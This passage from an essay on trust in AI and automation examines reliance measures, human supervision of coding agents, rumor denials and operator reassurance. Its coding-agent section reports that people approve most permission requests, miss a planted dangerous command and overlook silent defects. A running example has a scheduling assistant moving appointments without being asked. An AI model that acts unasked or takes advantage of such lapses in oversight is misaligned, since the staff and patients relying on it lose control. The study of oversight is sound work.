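People's attitudes are only fairly loosely linked to their behavior, even when they are free to choose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behavior. Surveying the clinic's staff would not reliably show whether anyone checks the calendar.

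### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is well calibrated when people trust a system about as much as it deserves. Too much trust can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

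Trust can be right on average and still be of little use. Suppose the clinic's assistant gets 98% of its moves right in spring, 80% in summer after an update and 50% in the fall after another. If asked each season how many moves she expects to be right, the nurse might say 78%, 76% and 74%. Her average matches the assistant's, at 76%, but she trusts it far too little in spring and far too much in the fall because her trust hardly changes when its accuracy changes a lot. Lee and See call this poor resolution.

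Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. If the assistant writes good reminder messages but fills gaps badly, a receptionist whose trust has high *functional* specificity will leave the messages alone and check how it fills gaps. People do make some distinctions like this. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults and found that 63% to 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as health and elections, but only 38% did on personal relationships. The survey didn't measure whether chatbots deserved this trust, so it can't show whether these distinctions were justified.

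*Temporal* specificity is harder to achieve, because people need to know what the system is doing now. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes with automated lane-keeping. Most of those who had received no training struggled to tell from the dashboard when the lane-keeping was inactive, according to the institute's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Drivers like these may judge the feature accurately in general and still rely on it to steer when it is inactive.

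### Why autonomy and reliability need separate beliefs

Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance (what a system does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Reliability falls under performance. Whether an assistant starts work unasked, or finishes it without approval, is closer to process, and the suspicion that it has goals of its own is closer to purpose. Lee and See were writing about controllers and autopilots, so applying their scheme to agents takes some interpretation. But it explains why good results can't settle how autonomous an assistant is. If an assistant's bookings have been sensible for a year, people have strong evidence that it performs well, but they still can't tell from the bookings whether anyone approved them.

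Crossing the two beliefs gives four predictions about what the clinic's staff will do:

| | They think it is reliable | They think it is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| They think it acts only on request | Use it freely and check nothing between requests | Check every answer, or stop asking, but don't look for changes overnight |
| They think it also acts unasked | Let it run and glance at the results | Restrict its permissions, switch it off or inspect the calendar every morning |

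People's beliefs about the assistant's reliability affect how carefully they check its work, while their beliefs about its autonomy affect where and when they look. A billing clerk who thinks the assistant is unreliable but acts only on request will examine every answer it gives her, yet may be slow to notice that it moved eleven appointments overnight. Staff who make the opposite mistake waste time checking the calendar every morning for unrequested moves when the assistant acts only on request.

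These predictions concern beliefs about what a system does. Beliefs about its mind may matter less. Chen and colleagues' companion video changed the mental capacities people attributed to language models, but not how often people agreed with a model.

### Measuring reliance on advice

Counting how often people follow an AI system can't show whether they follow it too much, because some of its advice is good. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of measures that take this into account. A person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then makes a final decision. The researchers set aside the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. The measures are:

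- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose a user is wrong and the AI is right in 40 cases, and the user switches to the AI's answer in 30 of them. In another 20 cases, the user is right and the AI is wrong, and the user keeps their own answer in 8.

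Relative AI reliance = 30 / 40 = 0.75

Relative self-reliance = 8 / 20 = 0.40

The user rejected good advice in 10 of 40 cases (25%) and accepted bad advice in 12 of 20 (60%). This is over-reliance, because the user usually gave in even after reaching the right answer alone. They followed the AI in 42 of the 60 cases, and only modestly more often when it was right.

The advice still helped, raising the number of these cases the user got right from 20 to 38. But a user who always followed the AI would have been right in 40, so this user's own judgment made the result slightly worse. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To meet that standard with the same 30 correct switches, the user would have had to hold firm in at least 11 of the 20 cases.

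People can also rely on AI too little. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Those who received plain advice had a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.72, which the researchers describe as severe under-reliance. When the software also highlighted the words behind its advice, relative AI reliance rose to 0.39 and relative self-reliance barely changed.

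"Severe" may be too harsh. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, and participants with plain advice were right 55.5% of the time on their own. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right less often.

In a newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such figures are hard to compare across studies because researchers use different terms for the same outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists these terms. For example, switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

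### When the system acts instead of advising

Schemmer and colleagues' measures require a person to make a first decision. Nobody at the clinic made one, because the assistant moved the appointments while the staff were asleep. The staff had no advice to accept or reject, and some may not have known there was anything to decide.

For a system that acts, reliance can instead be measured by the share of its bad actions that people stop or undo and the share of its good actions that they leave alone. Suppose the assistant makes 200 moves in a month, of which 20 are mistakes. The staff open 40 of the moves, including 6 of the mistakes, and recognize and undo 5 of those 6.

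Share of mistakes caught = share opened × share recognized = 6/20 × 5/6 = 0.25

The staff recognize most mistakes they look at, but they miss three quarters of all mistakes because they don't look at enough moves. Training them to judge moves better could raise the share they catch only from 0.25 to 0.30. Under-attribution reduces how many moves they check, because people who believe that the assistant acts only on request have no reason to open a move that nobody requested.

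The other measure, the share of good moves left alone, can make the staff's judgment look better than it is. Suppose the staff also undo 9 of the 180 good moves. They have left 171 alone, or 95%, but they never opened 146 of those. Of the 34 good moves they did open, they wrongly undid more than a quarter.

Both measures also require a complete record of what the system did, including actions nobody noticed. They need a time limit, because undoing a move is useless after the patient has arrived at the wrong hour, and someone has to decide which moves were mistakes. To supply the missing first decision, staff could schedule a sample of cases themselves before seeing the assistant's choices.

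### After people see an error

People often trust an automated aid at first and then abruptly lose that trust. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, while an automated aid gave its own verdict. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more.

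Students who saw unexplained errors tended to reject a good aid. The explanation raised trust even when the aid didn't deserve it, so students who received it risked accepting a bad aid. If the software company tells the clinic, even correctly, that a misread date caused Monday's moves, the staff may relax about all overnight moves, including those with other causes.

The kind of error matters too. Other experiments with target detection found that people lose trust in an aid when it fails on cases they find easy. People infer that a machine that misses an obvious target probably can't be trusted with a hard one, but what is easy for people can differ from what is easy for software. A receptionist who sees the assistant book a patient on a public holiday may conclude that it can't handle anything complicated, when it may just have no list of holidays.

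Distrust can also spread from one part of a system to another. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2010), Keller and Rice had people perform a simulated flight task while watching several gauges, each with its own automated aid. People merged their trust across the aids and treated a perfect aid much as they treated the unreliable ones beside it.

Distrusting the other aids after one failed was a mistake in the experiment, because a fault in one was no evidence about the others, but it may be reasonable elsewhere. If the clinic's reminder messages and overnight scheduling run on the same language model, a strange message is some evidence about the scheduling, but it is very little if they share only a logo. Staff who can't see how the parts are connected have no good way to judge how much to distrust the others when one fails, and the community that depends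 on them may hear that "the AI" failed without learning which part did.

### What a name suggests

In 2018 IIHS surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers by telephone to test whether a driver-assistance system's name alone affects what people think is safe to do while using it (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The survey covered five systems that could steer and control speed but required the driver to stay attentive. Each person heard two of the names, chosen at random, without the make of car or a description of the system, and said which activities would be safe while each system was on.

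Of the people asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems. For every activity in the survey, the share of people who thought it was safe was highest for "Autopilot".

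Respondents heard randomly assigned names, so the name very probably caused the difference. The word's meaning may not be the reason, though, because Tesla's system was already famous and some respondents may have been remembering news stories or videos. Few had driven a car with such a system, so the survey measures first impressions, not what experienced drivers do.

Another name was Cadillac's "Super Cruise", a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods if they watch the road. Most respondents who heard that name thought doing so would be unsafe. A name can therefore lead people to underestimate a system's autonomy as well as overestimate it.

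The order was different among owners. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. Fifty-three percent of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. IIHS suspects that design and marketing both contributed, and notes that Super Cruise commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. Because the owners had chosen their own cars and differed in age and sex, this comparison is much weaker evidence about cause than the naming survey. Still, it suggests that once people use a system, its capabilities can matter more than its name.

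Drivers may not notice how their own system shares control. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering adjustments, and most drivers believe theirs works this way whether or not it does, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Still, when asked about tense moments on the road, drivers whose cars do share the steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other drivers to say they would keep their hands off the wheel.

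In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in its marketing was misleading and broke state law. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla has since stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

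### How closely people supervise agents

Coding agents offer the best recent evidence on supervision because they can ask for permission before each action, and the software records the answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents.

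The same post describes an experiment that better shows how much protection the approvals provide. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

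Several things may have lowered these figures. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. But even if people protecting their own files caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

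After 50 harmless requests, a tester has good reason to trust the next one. In Lee and See's terms, that trust is well calibrated to the record so far but has no temporal specificity, so it doesn't drop at the one request where it should.

Many users stop receiving permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users may forget they made these choices, so someone who clicked "don't ask again" months ago may think the agent still asks.

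On August 14, 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several subscription plans so that an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it. The company announced the change and put a notice in the product, but a user who overlooked the notice would now underestimate how much the agent does without asking, even though their belief was correct in July.

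Reviewing results afterward doesn't make up for weak approvals. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The study recorded participants' gaze and physiological responses, as well as what they said and did. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. So when people confidently report that they checked an agent's work, they may mean only that they saw nothing wrong.

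People with technical jobs often don't supervise AI agents closely, sometimes for sensible reasons. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 40.2% of survey respondents said they let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely turned them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most developers thought supervising agents was demanding even when their workload fell. A clinic that buys an assistant to save the receptionist an hour a day may not have set aside the half hour she needs to check it.

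Counting approvals misses some of the supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start supervising when they configure the agent and plan the task, and continue through checking the result. A developer who limits an agent to one folder may have less need to read each request. Experienced Claude Code users also approve less and interrupt more. The timing of supervision also seems to matter. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people who could intervene in an agent's decisions as it made them caught errors that the researchers believe a later review would have missed.

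People whose trust closely tracks an agent's ability should step in less when it needs less help, so less supervision isn't always a sign of over-reliance. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But these averages can't show whether staff still stepped in when the agent was going wrong. The company's developers also know far more about Claude than a receptionist knows about her scheduler.

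### From individuals to communities

Almost all of these experiments put one person in front of one system. Dzindolet's students lost trust in the aid because of errors they saw themselves. Members of a dependent community also hear about errors that happened to other people. Suppose an assistant fails on one night in a hundred at each clinic. A receptionist who relies on her own experience will see a failure about every three months. If she belongs to a forum where 200 clinics report every failure, she will see about two reports a night, although the assistant is no less reliable. If each report damages her trust as much as a failure she sees in person, her trust will collapse.

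Hearing about an AI system's autonomy from other people doesn't necessarily change how much someone relies on it. Lee and See describe gossip and reputation as sources of trust between people, especially before they have direct experience of each other. The effect depends on how strong their ties are and whether the listener can connect other people's situations to their own. Lee and See found very little research on whether this holds for automation. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, which shows that such stories can change how people supervise agents, but not how often this happens.

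Groups could also supervise better than individuals if their members check independently. Three reviewers who each have a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command would together catch it about 35% of the time (1 − 0.864³). But colleagues who share a folk theory will tend to check the same things. If everyone at the clinic believes that the assistant acts only on request, three people will examine its answers and nobody will check the moves it made overnight. Each may also look less carefully because the other two are looking. Laboratory studies in which participants work alone can't reveal either problem.

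Participants in an experiment can ignore the system without consequence, which is the largest difference between them and staff who depend on one. Staff may lose all trust in a scheduling assistant and keep using it because their employer has no other scheduler. They then rely on it less in ways that are harder to see, such as keeping a printed copy of the calendar or a private list of patients whose appointments nobody should touch. The rate at which staff accept the assistant's schedule changes would stay the same even if a nurse had started phoning every patient to confirm the time.

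## What happens when operators deny or reassure

Eventually, the nurse who phones every patient to confirm the time will ask the software company what its assistant is doing. The company can deny her suspicion, correct it, or reassure her, and many official statements combine all three.

| Type of statement | What the company might say | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: this claim is false | "The assistant did not decide to move those appointments" | What did move them |
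| Correction: this happened instead | "The calendar link misread a date, and a nightly job moved eleven appointments to clear conflicts that didn't exist" | Whether it will happen again |
| Reassurance: do not worry | "Your calendar is in safe hands" | Whether the claim is true, and what happened |

The nurse could check the denial and the correction against a good enough log. She couldn't check the reassurance that way because it is about how she should feel, though it may still be reasonable or unreasonable.

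### Who issues the denial

Most of what psychologists know about rumor denials comes from Prashant Bordia, Nicholas DiFonzo and their colleagues. Bordia, DiFonzo and Schulz (2000) tested how much the source of a denial matters in *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*. Denials reduced people's belief in the rumor and their anxiety about it more when they thought the source was honest. The source's knowledge and status had no such general effect, but belief fell most when people thought the source was honest, knowledgeable and important.

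This is awkward for the software company, which knows more about the assistant than anyone else but also has a contract to protect. A denial is informative only if the speaker would be less likely to make it when the rumor is true. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant acted unasked. If the company always denies false claims and also denies nine true claims in ten, its denial should lower her estimate only to 28%. If it denies just two true claims in ten, its denial should lower her estimate to 8%. By this logic, an honest source who knows nothing shouldn't persuade anyone either. Honesty may have helped in the experiment because people assume that an honest person checks before denying something.

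*Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages*, by Bordia, Difonzo and colleagues, reports three laboratory studies that used a rumor about an e-mail virus. Denials with strong arguments and a calming tone had some success in reducing belief and anxiety. The denial's wording and the source's credibility made a difference among participants who considered the topic relevant to them. The researchers compared a fellow student and an official computer security body as sources, according to *Survival analysis of the duration of rumors during the COVID-19 pandemic*. People who depend on a system have good reason to find rumors about it relevant, so they will probably notice a weak argument in a denial.

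A trusted source can also calm people without changing what they believe. In *Countering Anti-Vaccination Rumors on Twitter*, Kim (2019) showed 400 people a vaccine rumor and then a reply contradicting it. Replies from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, reduced anxiety more than replies from an ordinary user. But the change in people's belief depended on their attitude toward mandatory vaccination. Strong arguments increased people's intention to vaccinate a child more than weak ones when they came from the CDC, but less when they came from an ordinary user. Kim had not predicted this reversal and tested many combinations, so it could easily be due to chance.

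Refusing to comment seems to be worse than denying a false rumor. In an experiment about a food manufacturer that DiFonzo describes in *Rumors*, a "no comment" statement left people as uncertain and suspicious as hearing the rumor alone did. DiFonzo told Caplan, in *How to Combat Gossip*, that companies that already have a strict policy of never commenting are an exception, because their silence reveals nothing about the particular rumor. He also warned that announcing "Our food products are safe" without saying why will make people wonder what prompted the announcement.

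Calming people may not stop a rumor if they distrust the operator. Bordia and DiFonzo's *Rumors during organizational change* describes four surveys in a manufacturing division that was cutting half of its workforce. Employees who trusted management tended to pass on rumors when they felt anxious or uncertain. Those who distrusted management passed them on either way, and their comments suggested that revenge was one motive. Hearing negative rumors repeatedly also predicted a further loss of trust, though the surveys can't establish that the rumors caused it. An operator that waits until people distrust it may find that lowering their anxiety no longer does much to stop rumors.

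### Why an alternative explanation helps

In a 1988 experiment, participants read reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned carelessly stored flammable chemicals, and a later one said there had been none. Many participants correctly recalled the retraction but still blamed the chemicals when asked about the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. People update the fact but not the conclusions they drew from it. Lewandowsky et al. (2012), who reviewed this research, recommend giving people an alternative explanation to replace the retracted one.

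Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Displacing misinformation about events*, measured how much an alternative explanation adds. They randomly assigned 1,000 Americans to read different sets of news items about Don Swensen, a fictional state senator who had suddenly resigned:

1. The control group learned only that he had resigned.
2. The innuendo group also read a suggestion that he had resigned because of a bribery investigation.
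3. The denial group then read his denial, backed by a letter from prosecutors saying he was not under investigation.
4. The explanation group read all of this and also learned that he was leaving to become president of a university, which he had not been free to announce.

The table shows how far each group's average differed from the control group's.

| | Innuendo | Denial added | Explanation also added |
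|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that he took bribes or broke the law (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.78 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Opinion of him (scale of 1 to 6) | −0.58 | −0.39 | +0.08 |

The denial alone removed about 29% of the false belief, and the denial with the explanation removed about 92%. Weighting the answers to match the US population more closely lowered these figures to 22% and 76%. Becoming a university president may also have improved people's opinion of Swensen directly, though it is less obvious why it would make him seem less likely to have taken bribes. People in the explanation group still thought, on average, that it was "somewhat likely" he had resigned because of a bribery investigation.

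The result fits what happened during the November outages, when officials' early denials didn't end the speculation. But it should also worry anyone who has to judge such statements, because the university story persuaded participants even though they had no way to check it. If the software company tells the clinic that a misread date moved the appointments, the staff will probably find this more convincing than a bare denial, even if the company is guessing.

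### How much corrections achieve

*How to Unring the Bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a meta-analysis of 65 studies, found a moderate average correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the misinformation less. The effect was much larger for misinformation that researchers had invented (0.48) than for real-world misinformation (0.14), which people may have heard many times and have reasons to believe. A belief about an AI system that staff have discussed for months is more like the real-world kind.

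Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) asked whether corrections return people to where they would have been without the misinformation. Across 32 studies, the misinformation still had a small influence on average after it was corrected, with a correlation of 0.05. Corrections can still be effective, because they can remove much of the influence of misinformation without removing all of it.

Corrections often persuade only some people, and averages can hide how many stay convinced. *Learning the truth not effective in battling rumors about NYC mosque* (Grabmeier, 2010) reports a study of people who had heard and believed a false rumor that the imam behind a planned Islamic center in New York sympathized with terrorists. Fewer than a third changed their minds after reading overwhelming evidence against it. The headline is too pessimistic, since persuading nearly a third of believers with a single text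 would be a success in many situations, but an operator can't assume one good statement will settle the matter.

Corrections also wear off. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, found that corrections lasted longer when they explained more. After one week, affirming the true claim worked better than retracting the false one, but after three weeks it did not.

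Experiments have mostly failed to find that denying a rumor makes people believe it more, though researchers used to worry that it could. The University of Queensland's *The boomerang effect of rumour denials*, a description of a 2002–2004 research project, states that this can often happen, and Lewandowsky et al. advised people to avoid repeating a myth when correcting it. But when Wood and Porter (2019) later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, they found no backfire they could reproduce reliably. An operator that knows a claim is false therefore has little reason to stay silent for fear of spreading it.

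A company can also repair its reputation without correcting a rumor. *Using information processing theory to design marketing strategies* (Tybout, Calder and Sternthal, 1981) examined a false rumor that McDonald's used worm meat in its hamburgers. Refuting the rumor directly did not restore people's opinion of the restaurant. Linking worms with fine French cooking did, and so did asking people about their own visits to McDonald's, which brought other memories to mind. Neither method addressed whether the rumor was true, so an AI company could use them just as easily if a rumor about its system were true.

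### Mad cow disease

The best-documented case of reassurance going wrong concerns bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that scientists identified in British cattle in 1986. In February 1989, an expert group under the zoologist Richard Southwood told the British government that a risk to humans was remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Later that year, the government banned the cattle organs most likely to carry the disease from human food.

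Over the following years, ministers and officials repeated the first half of Southwood's message far more than the second. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, Agriculture Minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. The chief medical officer announced that British beef was safe to eat. On March 20, 1996, the government reported that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. The new form has since killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

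The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, did not find that the government had lied. Officials had believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry nevertheless concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the government announced the probable link in 1996, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what it told them about other risks.

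The inquiry also criticized the government for not telling the people who had to carry out the precautions that humans might be at risk. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard that beef is safe has less reason to remove every trace of spinal cord. Similarly, if the company persuades the clinic's receptionist that the assistant is harmless, she may stop checking the overnight moves, and she may be the only person who checks them.

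Hindsight makes this case look simpler than it was. Most remote risks never materialize, and justified reassurances don't lead to inquiries. Still, the government could have avoided much of the damage with what it knew at the time, because Southwood had already warned that the assessment might be wrong.

### What openness costs

Openness also has drawbacks, which Petersen and colleagues (2021) measured in experiments with representative samples of Americans and Danes. They compared vague, reassuring messages about a COVID-19 vaccine with messages that openly described its good or bad features. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, more than 13,000 people took part, half from each country, and the researchers registered their plans in advance.

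Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased support for conspiracy theories. The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a message, so they can't show how long the trust would last or whether people would act on it.

Lower acceptance isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who decides against a vaccine after learning of a real drawback may be overreacting or weighing it sensibly. If the company admits that the assistant can move appointments without being asked, some staff at the clinic will want to remove its permission to do so, and they may be right if the patients are fragile.

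Admitting uncertainty appears to reduce confidence less than disclosing a drawback does. In December 2020, Stedtnitz et al. ran a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people. Some participants saw a single figure for how safe and effective a hypothetical vaccine was, while others also saw a confidence interval, the range within which the true value probably lay. Seeing the range did not make people less likely to believe the figures or less willing to take the vaccine. The participants then learned that the results were worse than expected but still within the range. Those who had seen the range lost some confidence in the vaccine, but less than those who had not.

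A British trial in April 2021 also found that disclosing risks did little to reduce trust. Researchers randomly assigned 2,928 adults to read one of three messages about a vaccine, according to The Communication Initiative. One was a persuasive message adapted from the National Health Service website, and the others set out risks as well as benefits and stated how good the evidence was. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers trusted the balanced approach no less than the persuasive one, and that readers with neutral or negative views of the vaccine, whom persuasion most needs to reach, trusted it slightly more.

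Effects are harder to measure outside experiments. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what they heard from scientists and politicians about COVID-19 had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that important information was missing. But people can misjudge what changed their minds, and those who already distrusted the authorities may have been inclined to blame them.

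### When people should worry less

Needless fear does harm, so "don't worry" is sometimes the correct message. DiFonzo cites rumors after Hurricane Katrina that the floodwater in New Orleans was toxic, which kept many workers from joining rescue operations. Rumors also harm people who hear them but don't believe them. After an earthquake in India in 1934, such people still acted on rumors of further disasters.

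A true warning can cause needless fear too. In October 1995, British regulators warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. Many women stopped taking it, and researchers later estimated that England and Wales had about 13,000 additional abortions the following year. The risk had doubled from about one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000, and pregnancy itself carries a higher risk of clots than the pill does. Including these numbers would have made the warning more reassuring and more informative.

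Officials sometimes overestimate the risk of panic. Sociologists who study disasters have found that mass panic is rare and that people usually help one another. But even without panicking, people can do themselves a lot of harm by avoiding something useful. If the clinic's staff switch off a reliable scheduling assistant and return to paper lists, patients may wait longer for treatment, and nobody will report the delay as an AI incident.

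Anxiety is also unpleasant in itself, and a calming tone was part of what helped in the virus-rumor experiments. The British government erred over BSE by claiming more certainty than it had, rather than by trying to keep people calm. A company that has checked every overnight move for a month and found one error in 200 can fairly tell staff that errors are uncommon. If it hasn't checked, it has no basis for saying so and is only trying to end the conversation.

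### The phone that seems to listen

Many people believe their phones secretly listen to conversations to choose advertisements. They typically cite experiences such as mentioning a tent to a friend at lunch and seeing an ad for tents that evening. This is a belief about autonomy, since the phone would be recording without anyone asking it to and hiding it.

Companies have denied for a decade that they listen to people through their phones to choose ads. Facebook said in 2016 that it did not use the microphone for this. When a US senator asked its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the idea in April 2018, he called it a "conspiracy theory" and said Facebook didn't do it. In a 2019 Consumer Reports survey, 43% of American smartphone owners said they believed their phones recorded conversations without permission. The survey doesn't prove that the denials had no effect, because nobody knows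 how many people would have believed this without them. In October 2025, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was still making videos to deny that the company listens through phones.

The best-known independent test, *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018), examined 17,260 Android apps. The researchers searched the apps' code for functions that could use the camera, microphone or screen, and ran many of the apps on phones while recording what the apps sent over the internet. They found no app that covertly recorded audio and sent it out, but some apps recorded the screen, which they could do without asking for permission. GoPuff, a food delivery app, sent an outside analytics company video of people using the app, including a page where they typed their zip code.

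The test could have missed some kinds of listening. An automated program operated the phones, and an app that turned speech into text before sending it might have escaped notice. The study also didn't cover iPhones. But secret recording on the scale people imagine would involve a great many phones, and researchers have had strong reasons to look for it. Its absence from a sample this large is therefore good evidence against the popular theory.

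People go on believing it because, even after the denial, they still have the tent ad to explain. Mosseri offered several alternatives. The person may have searched for tents or visited a shop's website, friends with similar interests may have done so, or the person may have scrolled past the ad before lunch without noticing it, which might even be why they mentioned tents. It could also be a coincidence. If someone talks about ten products a day, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of turning up in an ad that evening for unrelated reasons, they can expect three or four matches a year. The chance of at least one in a year is about 97%. They will probably remember a match far better than the thousands of products that never turned up.

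These answers are better than a denial, but users can't easily confirm any of them. The phone's owner can't see which friend's search or which past purchase led to the ad, while the conversation at lunch is vivid and recent. In the terms Popowski and colleagues use for ranking algorithms, speech is an available explanation, unlike purchase data.

The belief also resembles some things that really happened. In 2019 Facebook admitted that it had paid contractors to transcribe some users' voice chats, to check how well its software had understood them. These users had turned on automatic transcription in Messenger, but many would not have expected a person to listen. In 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over recordings that its assistant Siri had made after switching on by accident. Apple denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles.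 In another case, the rumor came from a company's own advertising. The American media company Cox Media Group promoted a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly targeted ads using conversations near people's devices, but the company later said that it didn't listen to conversations.

None of this shows that Facebook chose ads by listening through phones. But a claim that draws on facts is harder to dispel. The Institute for Public Relations' *Effects of Online Rumors on Attribution of Crisis Responsibility* describes an experiment with 366 people about a food-poisoning crisis. Participants believed rumors that made factual claims more than those that expressed opinions, and blamed the organization more after reading them.

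Above all, a denial addresses the literal claim, while the worry behind it is often broader. "My phone is listening" can mean that the microphone is on, or that companies have personal information people never agreed to share. Microphone recordings are very probably not the explanation for ads, but companies often do have such information. On the day of Mosseri's video, Instagram's parent company, Meta, announced that it would start using people's conversations with its AI chatbot to personalize ads. Someone worried about private conversations turning into ads could reasonably feel that the denial missed the point, even if it was accurate.

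A blanket denial about an AI agent can fail in the same way, because "it acts on its own" also has several meanings. Anthropic's early denial about Claude Code left many users wondering why the product had become worse. Suppose the scheduling company tells the clinic that its assistant "never acts on its own", meaning it has no will and only follows its settings. The receptionist uses the phrase to describe changes nobody asked for, so she takes this as a promise that the assistant will leave the calendar alone at night. When she finds three more appointments moved the next morning, she will conclude the company lied.

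## What operators can do besides reassure

The scheduling company could have given the clinic a number instead of a promise. Suppose its logs show that nobody approved 20% of the assistant's actions last month. Half of the staff have heard about the overnight moves and think the figure is 60%. The other half think it is 5%. The company can reassure everyone that people closely supervise the assistant, or it can publish the figure along with some examples of actions that nobody approved. The results might look like this:

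| | Before | After reassurance | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's estimate | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| First group's error | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| Second group's estimate | 5% | 2% | 15% |
| Second group's error | 15 points | 18 points | 5 points |
| Average estimate | 32.5% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Average error | 27.5 points | 19 points | 7.5 points |

Reassurance lowers everyone's estimate of the system's autonomy, so people who already underestimate it end up further from the truth. Correction lowers the estimates that are too high and raises those that are too low, which makes both groups more accurate.

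A company that looked only at the average estimate would choose the wrong message, because that message's average of 21% is closer to the truth than the other's 22.5%. Average error is a better measure, but it can also hide harm, since reassurance cuts it from 27.5 points to 19 while making half of the staff less accurate.

Trust would be an even worse measure. Both groups would probably trust the assistant more after the reassurance. The second group might trust it less after the correction, which would count as a failure on a trust survey, even though these staff now have a good reason to check the calendar in the morning.

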